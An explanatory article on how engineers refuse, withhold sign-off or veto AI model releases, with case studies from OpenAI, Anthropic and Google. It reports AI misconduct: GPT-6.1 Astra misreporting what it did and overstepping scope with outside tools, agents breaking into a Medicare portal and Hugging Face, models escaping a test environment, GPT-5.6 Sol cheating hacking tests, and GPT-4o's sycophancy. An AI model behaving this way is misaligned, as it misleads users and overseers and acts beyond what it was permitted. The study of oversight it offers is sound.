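# Engineer refusal and peer veto in decisions to deploy machine learning models

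## What does it mean to refuse or veto a model release?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether for the public, for selected customers or inside the company that built it. Somebody has to decide whether a model is ready, and the engineers and researchers who built and tested it sometimes think it is not. They may say so, decline to work on the release, or withhold an approval that the release needs.

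How much a refusal achieves depends largely on the company's rules. A veto is a recognised power to stop a release, even when others want it to go ahead, until someone lifts or overrides the veto. In a peer veto, working engineers and researchers hold this power, individually or in small groups, instead of managers or the board. The stakes are highest at frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

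### One release from start to finish

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the updated model tended to flatter users and agree with them. A few days later, in May 2025, the company published a detailed account of its release process, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The process starts with a candidate model. To make one, engineers take a base model, which has already been through its main training, and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Small changes from various teams are tested separately before the engineers combine them into one candidate, and changes that each looked good alone can cause problems together.

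Next, OpenAI runs automated tests on maths, coding, conversation and personality, which it calls offline evaluations. Experienced staff also talk to the model to catch what the automated tests miss. The safety tests include blocking evaluations, which a model must pass before release. For models that might be among the most capable, OpenAI also checks whether they could help with severe harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses (red teaming). Last, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of users on the old one.

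These steps did not all have the same force in May 2025:

| Step | What it examined | Effect on a launch at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Informed the decision |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Informed the decision |
| Core safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Could block |
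| Tests for deception and invented facts | Misbehaviour by the model itself | Mostly tracked progress |
| Severe-risk tests, for potentially frontier models | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Could block, through leadership |
| Red teaming, for frontier models and risky new products | Resistance to attack, unknown risks | Carried weight in the decision |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences, usage | Informed the decision |

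People in an A/B test are already using the model, so deployment begins before anyone makes the final decision. A tester who thinks the model is dangerous to its users has to say so before the test starts rather than wait until launch.

Sign-off is an approval that the process requires before a release can proceed. OpenAI set rules for sign-off on the most serious risks in its safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff reported test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The panel could recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak. OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject the panel's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw those decisions. The framework covered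 a routine update only if the model's abilities had grown unexpectedly and by a lot. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

Rollout and rollback are the last stages of a release. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff monitored the early signs over the weekend, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A release can still be stopped after launch, but in this case users had already had the model for days.

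One person can say no at almost any point along this path. An engineer can decline to build the candidate, an expert tester can report that something feels wrong, and whoever runs a blocking evaluation can decline to record a pass. A member of the advisory panel can argue against deployment, a senior leader can reject a favourable recommendation, and staff watching the rollout can call for a rollback. Most of these people could only inform the decision. In April 2025, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway. The company later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement, but it announced no change in who decides.

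### Six ways of saying no

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the ways to refuse or veto a release. A company plans to release a coding assistant on Thursday. On Monday Ines, the lead tester, finds that the assistant sometimes deletes the logs of what it did during long jobs.

Ines, the lead tester, writes to the launch team that a model's release should wait because of a problem. This is an objection, a stated view that binds nobody, and the team keeps its date. Her manager then asks her to write a paragraph for the safety report that describes the problem as minor. She declines. This is a refusal, a decision not to do a task that others may still do, and a colleague writes the paragraph that evening. But the release form also requires the lead tester's approval, and Ines does not give it. This is withholding sign-off, and it stops the release, at least until her manager appoints a new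 lead tester or drops that requirement from the form.

Suppose the company's rules had given Ines a veto instead. Neither a new lead tester nor an impatient vice-president could undo it. The release would wait until Ines lifted the veto or a higher authority named in the rules overrode it by deciding to proceed anyway. If she were overridden, she could resign, which would end her own part in the release but would not stop it. She could also report the problem to outsiders, such as a regulator or a journalist, who may have powers or an audience that she lacks, whether or not she resigned.

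A withheld sign-off and a veto can look identical to outsiders at first, but they differ in what management can do next. If management can get around the missing approval by reassigning the task, the person who withheld it had a role in the procedure but no real power over the outcome.

Real cases do not always fit these distinctions neatly. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people who work on software, most of them outside AI, about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. One interviewee thought that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He openly refused to do it and told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Other respondents refused in secret. One, assigned to build a system to get past spam filters, built it badly on purpose, and another only pretended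 to finish the work. Secret refusal would be a poor way to address safety concerns, since colleagues may rely on the bad work and nobody learns of the objection.

### Why a refusal is weaker than a veto

A refusal removes one person's labour. A veto stops everyone, including the people who would gladly do the work.

A simple example shows how much more power a veto gives an engineer than a refusal does. Suppose that five engineers could each prepare a release alone, and that each independently has a one-in-five chance of thinking the model too dangerous. If they can only refuse, the release stops only when all five do, which happens about once in 3,000 cases (0.2 to the fifth power). If each holds a veto, one objection is enough, and the release stops about two times in three (1 minus 0.8 to the fifth power). Real colleagues talk to one another and tend to have the same doubts, which raises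 the first figure and lowers the second, but the gap stays very large. A veto also lets one mistaken engineer stop a safe release.

Refusal works only if the person is hard to replace or if others join in. The accounts that Widder and colleagues collected fit this pattern. One respondent turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. He later wished he had taken the job and done it badly. Another had been the only person on a project with serious programming skill and thought that leaving had probably doomed it. A contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he resigned. One interviewee thought that management might give way if it stood to lose "a big chunk of employees", but that the effect of a lone ultimatum depended on who made it. These accounts are volunteers' recollections, so they illustrate how refusal can work but can't be used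 to estimate how often it does.

Refusal and veto need different justifications. An engineer who refuses to work on a release asks nothing of colleagues who disagree, so a private conviction is reason enough. A veto binds those colleagues too, so they can fairly expect reasons they can check and a way to lift the veto if those reasons turn out to be wrong.

### Why internal use counts

People usually call a model "released" when the public gets it, but the company that built it has often been using it for months by then. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first. Internal deployment may come before a public release or last for the model's whole life. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months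 before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*), and Anthropic said that it had used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before release.

Using a model inside the company is deployment in the full sense because the model does real work and can do real damage. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones, and some comply with any request. They also tend to have far wider permissions, and may read the company's private code, run programs on its servers or start training other models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing just before public release is too late, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and it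 can pursue goals that nobody intended. METR says companies should at least test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

Events in July 2026 supported the argument. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, then restored it in limited form. Monitoring of the model's internal use had revealed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company also disclosed that month that models under test had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026).

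Rules differ on whether they cover internal use of a model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's law on frontier developers, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. But the law also requires large developers to explain how they review risks when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and to regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper object that the law leaves "extensively" undefined. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covered agents for internal use only if they were a substantial advance in capability. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models "in some cases", where the danger is that a model evades human oversight.

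If a veto applies only to public release, the company can respond by keeping the model for internal use, with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were debating in November 2026 whether future frontier models should stay internal. An Anthropic spokesperson responded, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But a veto over internal use is harder to design, because there may be no launch day. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that developers continuously retrain and connect to other systems, without natural checkpoints, so the rules would have to set points at which someone can refuse.

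A company's internal use of AI models may also weaken ordinary refusal. If a model can do the task that an engineer declines, management does not need to find a willing colleague. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

### Safety grounds and moral grounds

People also refuse or veto a release for different reasons. A safety objection is that the model may fail, misbehave or help someone do harm. Engineers can also object morally to a customer or a use, as many do to military work, even if the model works perfectly.

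Evidence can often settle a safety objection. One of the engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed reported a fault in software that simulated the safety of construction cranes. Coworkers took the report seriously, investigated, and traced the fault to a data entry error. Testing could not have settled the moral question of a respondent who wondered whether work on military training software contributed to "the ills of imperialism". Another respondent's employer had a policy that nobody had to take part in military software projects. A right to step aside seems a reasonable answer to a moral objection, since it spares the objector's conscience and leaves colleagues free to follow theirs. But it doesn't resolve a safety objection, because the model is just as dangerous if someone else finishes it, so the case for a veto is much stronger on safety grounds.

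Records of refusals often mix worries about physical danger with worries about the customer. Widder and colleagues deliberately asked about ethical concerns of any kind, so their study includes a crane fault and a worry about self-driving cars alongside spam and payday lending. Military work was the most common concern, raised by 17 respondents, ahead of privacy, advertising and surveillance. A single objection can also combine both worries. One respondent feared that military clients were using the software to harm innocent civilians, and fixing a bug would have resolved neither the danger nor the objection to the customer.

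## When have practitioners stopped or delayed a release?

AI companies have held back several models on safety grounds, and Google gave up some military work after its staff protested. It is much harder to show that engineers or researchers caused these decisions. To an outsider, a delay looks the same whether a tester refused to approve the model, the model failed a test, executives feared bad publicity, or the model was running late anyway.

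The table summarizes who objected in six cases, what formal power they had, how long the release was delayed, and how good the evidence is that the objection caused the delay. These details help to tell these explanations apart. The two Google cases concern a security feature and a contract rather than a model release, but they are the best-known examples of staff getting their way.

| Case | Who objected | Formal power | Length of the delay | Evidence that the objection caused it |
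|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Unnamed researchers who tested it | Unknown | Cancelled; a successor followed in November | Good for the test results, thinner for the researchers' part |
| Some work on Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | Nobody named | A threshold in the safety framework | 27 days from announcement to launch | Good for the test results, none for any person |
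| Open-weight model (OpenAI, July 2025) | Nobody named | Unknown | About three weeks | Weak |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Nobody named | Unknown | About two months until a safer version | Good for the company's reason, none for any person |
| Air-gap feature (Google, 2018) | Nine engineers | None | Probably years | Fairly good |
| Project Maven (Google, 2018) | Thousands of staff | None | Google let the contract run out | Strong |

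### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped the October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed the decision to Reuters, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

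The testers found that the model was less honest about its own work than GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", which means keeping to what the user has asked for and permitted. Zeff reported that GPT-6.1 Astra would continue with a task without asking, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

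Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose an office manager asks such a model to tidy a shared folder, and it deletes another department's files. Someone can restore them the same afternoon if the model reports the deletion, but nobody will know to look if it reports that it only renamed a few documents.

Outsiders cannot tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, noted that the Journal gave only the areas that the two evaluations covered and did not identify the evaluations. GPT-6 Astra was also unusually well behaved, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published just before releasing that model. Staff had set it very hard hacking exercises in which it could cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56%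 of runs without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have fallen well short of GPT-6 Astra and still behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers had been using that summer.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it described its work to users, although it had improved in some ways, including on "laziness". In a longer statement quoted in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026), Jain described a trade-off between a model that gives up or asks for permission at every obstacle, which is not much use, and one that never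 stops, which will sooner or later do something its user would have forbidden. The same changes that made GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent quite possibly also made it overstep.

If so, the testers had found a tradeoff, and someone had to decide how much overstepping to accept in return for a model that finishes the job. A tester and a product manager could easily disagree about that.

OpenAI has not made clear who cancelled the launch. Zeff credited unnamed researchers with raising the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome, but neither identified the person or committee responsible. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called it a "seemingly unilateral decision" by OpenAI. The model may have failed a blocking evaluation, which would have stopped the release without anyone having to argue against it. Executives may equally have seen disappointing results and chosen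 to stop. In either case the researchers' findings mattered, but the public accounts don't suggest that the researchers held a veto. If Jain made the decision herself, it would not have been a peer veto, because she runs a department.

The case marks a change from April 2025, when OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. Seventeen months later, poor results on deception and overstepping were enough to stop a major launch.

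Two circumstances probably made it easier for OpenAI to listen. The first was that customers missed only an upgrade and still had a very good product. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only a week earlier (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). OpenAI said it would work on the safety of later models instead, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so for customers the cancellation was much like a delay of about a month.

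The other circumstance was two recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents. One agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June, and others broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In the week before the cancellation, Kanchwala reported, the company said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. Launching a model known to misuse external tools would have been awkward even for executives who cared only about publicity. Because the researchers' concerns and the company's interests both favored cancellation, the case can't show what would have happened if they had conflicted.

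The cancellation also applied only to release to users. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". That implies a lower bar for internal deployment, and staff may have kept using a model that the company thought too unreliable for customers.

Some commentators welcomed the decision but disliked how it was made. Jackson argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London whom Sunil quoted, made a similar point about the absence of regulators. If OpenAI's leadership had wanted to go ahead, there was no regulator to stop them, and as far as anyone outside knows, the testers could not have stopped them either.

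### The August pause on Astra

OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra itself a few weeks earlier, citing a written rule in its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the framework's "critical" level of hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards.

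OpenAI said in its September account that a model counts as critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human involved. A model also counts as critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but the staff who tested it worried that the answers might have been in its training data. They therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate exercise led by human experts, it worked out how to take control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a single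 file.

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer for related reasons. After the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, the company halted some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the August announcement added a pause on internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. OpenAI held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

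OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 7 August, "We need a little longer to do this safely." The phased release of GPT-6 Astra began 27 days later, on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI had not announced a launch date before the pause, so outsiders can't tell how much later than planned the model arrived.

The pause is unusual because it covers internal work as well as public release. It is also the clearest case here of the use of a formal power, but that power lay in a threshold the company had written down in advance. The testers had real influence because their measurement triggered the rule, which would have applied even if none of them had objected to the launch or worried about it. The rule would not have helped a tester with a serious concern that no threshold covered.

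That month, Michael Dalton, of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Dalton was describing company policy, and Axios did not report that he or any colleague had forced it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* also quoted Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, saying there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after the break-in. Shipper does not work at OpenAI, and his remark does not show that the researchers' concern changed the decision.

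### Two company decisions with no known objector

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed its first open-weight model in years, a model that anybody can download and run on their own computers. Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to an "unexpected and quite amazing" research result and did not mention safety (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI’s open model is delayed*). In July, days before the new launch date, OpenAI delayed the model again. Altman wrote that the company needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and that he didn't know how long this would take (PhoneArena, *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*). OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

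Caution made particular sense here because any objection had to come before the release. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, but it could not have taken back a model that people had already downloaded.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a tester's objection led to the July delay. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, praised the model's abilities and said that the bar for releasing it openly was high, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. But he was a senior manager explaining the decision, so his remarks don't show that a researcher had pressed for it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released its Kimi K2 model that week, and OpenAI might have welcomed time to improve its own. There is no evidence that this was the real reason, but the chief executive's short post is not enough to rule it out.

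In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview rather than delaying it. The company judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to offer to the public. Kobie (2026) recalled in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Anthropic gave access only to approved organisations, so that defenders could repair their systems first. This was still deployment, since selected customers were using the model from the start. In June Anthropic released a safer version, and Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

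Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by choice, whereas OpenAI slowed Astra under a rule. Anthropic wrote at the time that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required the restriction. Two months earlier, it had weakened that policy's commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it. Anthropic announced the restriction as a company decision and named no engineer or researcher behind it, so it is unclear whether its researchers argued hard for the restriction or found that their executives already agreed.

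### Google's engineers in 2018

At Google the objectors are much easier to find, but their grounds were moral: they did not want to work for the military.

In early 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts. In June, Bloomberg reported that Urs Hölzle, Google's most senior technical executive, had responded by postponing it, although another of Bloomberg's sources said the engineers had only reduced its scope.

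The nine engineers had no formal power, and Google could surely have replaced them. Their refusal seems to have worked because they were respected and many colleagues shared their view, so forcing the issue would have been damaging. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because Bloomberg relied on unnamed insiders. The victory was also temporary, as Google now sells an air-gapped version of its cloud and announced in 2024 that the US government had authorised it for top-secret work.

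The larger protest that spring concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Google's part in it, and about a dozen resigned. In June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. According to Gizmodo, she said that the backlash had been terrible for the company. An executive's statement that the protest was the reason is about the best evidence of cause an outsider could get, and none of the cases at OpenAI or Anthropic has comparable evidence.

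Google, however, kept working on the project until its contract ran out, and other contractors then continued it. The staff had asked for an end to their employer's involvement, and they got it. If their objection had been that the software was unsafe, this would have been a poor result, because the Pentagon went on using such software.

A few days after Greene's announcement, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms, but allowed other military work. It dropped both bans in February 2025. Its current principles instead include appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched an AI service for its staff, and Google's Gemini was the first model on it.

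### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Most successful objections probably never become news. Suppose a tester tells a launch team that a model is not ready, the team agrees, and engineers spend two weeks fixing the problem. If the company had not announced a release date, outsiders cannot tell that the release was delayed. The harm the tester feared does not happen, so there is no accident to investigate, and the people involved have usually promised confidentiality.

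Companies have reasons to publicize their own restraint. Doing so reassures customers and may impress governments. OpenAI told the White House about its plan to delay Astra while officials were working out how to evaluate new models before release. Publicizing restraint also advertises how powerful the product is. OpenAI attracted a lot of attention in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous, and it published the whole model nine months later. The timing of an announcement can also be useful. Jain's interview about GPT-6.1 Astra appeared on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference, and the blogger Manton Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, guessed that the company had timed it so that nobody would arrive expecting the new model.

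That was only a guess. Axios reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about the dangers of AI, which they would be unlikely to want if the warnings were obviously good for business. Even if OpenAI hoped to gain from saying it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, it did keep the model from its customers.

Public reports can mislead anyone trying to estimate how often testers stop a release. Suppose that in one year testers quietly stop 20 releases, one of which becomes public, while executives stop two more on their own initiative and announce both. A newspaper reader would count three stopped releases and credit executives with two of them, although testers stopped 20 of the 22. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the bias, but nobody has the real numbers. Researchers who count protests and refusals from press reports have the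 same problem.

Internal testers' findings can end the launch of a leading model even when it is only weeks away, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. The known delays at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks or a couple of months, and no company had to abandon a whole line of products. That may be because longer delays are rarer, or because companies are less willing to accept them. Google held back its chatbot until a competitor's success led the company to reconsider, which suggests that a delay becomes harder to sustain once rivals have gone ahead.

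There is also no known case of an engineer single-handedly stopping the release of a frontier model against the wishes of the company's leaders. This is weak evidence that it rarely happens, because such a case would make an excellent news story and journalists have spent years looking for stories inside these companies. Confidentiality agreements and fear for their careers would keep some such engineers quiet, but probably not all of them forever. In all four cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, the leadership either made the decision or accepted it. Engineers who stop a release today therefore probably do so mostly by persuading leaders, or by producing a test result that leaders have already agreed to respect.

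## When were objections overruled, and what followed?

Several companies have gone ahead with deployments after their own staff warned them not to, and the warnings failed in different ways. OpenAI heard its testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update but decided that favorable metrics outweighed them. A director at Google allegedly softened her reviewers' findings before senior leaders saw them. Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 on users in India without the safety review it had agreed on with OpenAI. At Uber, a manager sent executives a detailed warning about the company's self-driving cars five days before one of the cars killed a woman.

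A power to block a release would have helped in some of these cases much more than in others.

### Outweighed: the GPT-4o update

When OpenAI's staff were deciding whether to launch the update in April 2025, the automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. OpenAI later wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

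The update was fully live by Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon reported alarming replies, several of which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected. When one user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They reduced the harm that night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and began the full rollback on Monday. In its account on Friday 2 May, the company said that launching had been "the wrong call".

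OpenAI overruled the testers because "slightly off" didn't name a fault that anyone could measure or fix. The company also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, which might have measured what they had noticed.

The A/B test was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be, because engineers had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to help train the update and to help judge it. A model that has learned to please the people who rate it will tend to do well when similar people rate it again. The testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI's written guidelines required, and those guidelines tell models not to be sycophantic.

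OpenAI also framed the choice in a way that made the testers unlikely to prevail. By its own account, it asked whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". A less drastic option was to wait a few days and find out what felt off. Someone could have shown both versions of the model twenty terrible business plans and counted how many each one praised. That test would have taken an afternoon and might well have made a vague objection specific.

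A veto might not have changed much here. OpenAI has not said whether any tester asked for a delay, and people whose main concern is a model's tone would probably hesitate to stop a launch over it.

OpenAI promised to let testers' judgement block a launch over deception, invented facts, unreliability or personality problems, even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would sometimes run an "alpha" trial first, with users who had volunteered to give feedback.

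Outsiders have had trouble checking whether OpenAI kept these promises. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found only high-level summaries of the fixes and no independent verification, and it was still asking who had authorised the April update. The best later evidence is the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that bad behaviour can now stop a release. But that model's faults showed up in evaluations, and there is no public case of OpenAI holding back a model because experienced testers felt something was wrong but could not yet support it with evidence.

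The promise also depends on testers being willing to speak. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended its decision.

### Softened: Google's chatbot

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, and did not offer a chatbot to the public until much later, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today. Staff kept arguing for years about whether the benefits of such systems outweighed the risks.

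Google also kept some unwelcome research from appearing under its name. In 2020 it blocked a paper by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, on the abusive and discriminatory language that large models can produce. In 2022 its reviewers asked another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, to substantially change a paper on the privacy and security risks of the biggest models. He refused and published it through the French university where he also worked.

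Google's caution about releasing a chatbot ended within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, then had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of powerful executives, to drop its "customary caution". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm.

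That December, Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation team, told her staff they might have to compromise. Her team checked products against Google's AI principles, and the company scored each product's readiness in several categories. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough to launch, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

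Employees who tried the new chatbot, Bard, were often scathing. One called it "a pathological liar". Another repeatedly asked it how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would end in a crash. A third thought its scuba diving tips could kill someone. In February 2023 an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

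In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, her reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should proceed. She also told the paper that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks they had missed. She said in a statement to Bloomberg that she passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

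Gennai does not deny editing the document, and her point about the reviewers' role comes close to explaining why the recommendation had to be removed. The two sides disagree about whether she made the risks look smaller, and nobody outside Google can settle that without both versions. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* later reported the same allegation from an anonymous source, who rejected Gennai's defence in crude terms. Google replied that these were "old claims" from one former employee and misrepresented how it launches products. The source may be one of the people who had already talked to the Times or Bloomberg, so the interview adds little independent support.

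If the allegation is true, the senior leaders may have approved Bard without knowing that two reviewers wanted to stop it, which is worse than knowingly overruling them. A summary can omit an objection without containing a false statement. For example, a reviewer might write, "Do not launch: it gives lethal advice to divers," and a manager might summarize this as "Risks include inaccurate advice; disclaimers will help." An executive who read only the summary would have no reason to call the reviewer.

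A rule that the reviewers' own words go to the people who decide would have been a simpler way to prevent this than a veto. A veto would have helped too, since the reviewers had already decided to recommend blocking the release. The leaders who wanted Bard out would presumably have overridden it, but they would have had to do so openly.

The review process was weak in other ways. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for reviews of research papers, some sensitive topics and Google's cloud business. Fox Business' source said reviews were assigned through an online form, with no alerts and usually no deadlines. The source also said that after another department absorbed Gennai's team, reviewers spent less time on how a model might hurt users and more on how it might hurt Google.

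### Skipped: the Deployment Safety Board

A review board can block only the models that are submitted to it. In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor and partner, set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed that models reaching certain levels of ability would be reviewed before their first release, and that release would, at least on paper, require the board's approval. Microsoft later cited GPT-4 as one of the models the board had reviewed.

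Microsoft nevertheless tested an early version of GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation on how OpenAI's directors found out. An employee took Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had just briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said of the missing review, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

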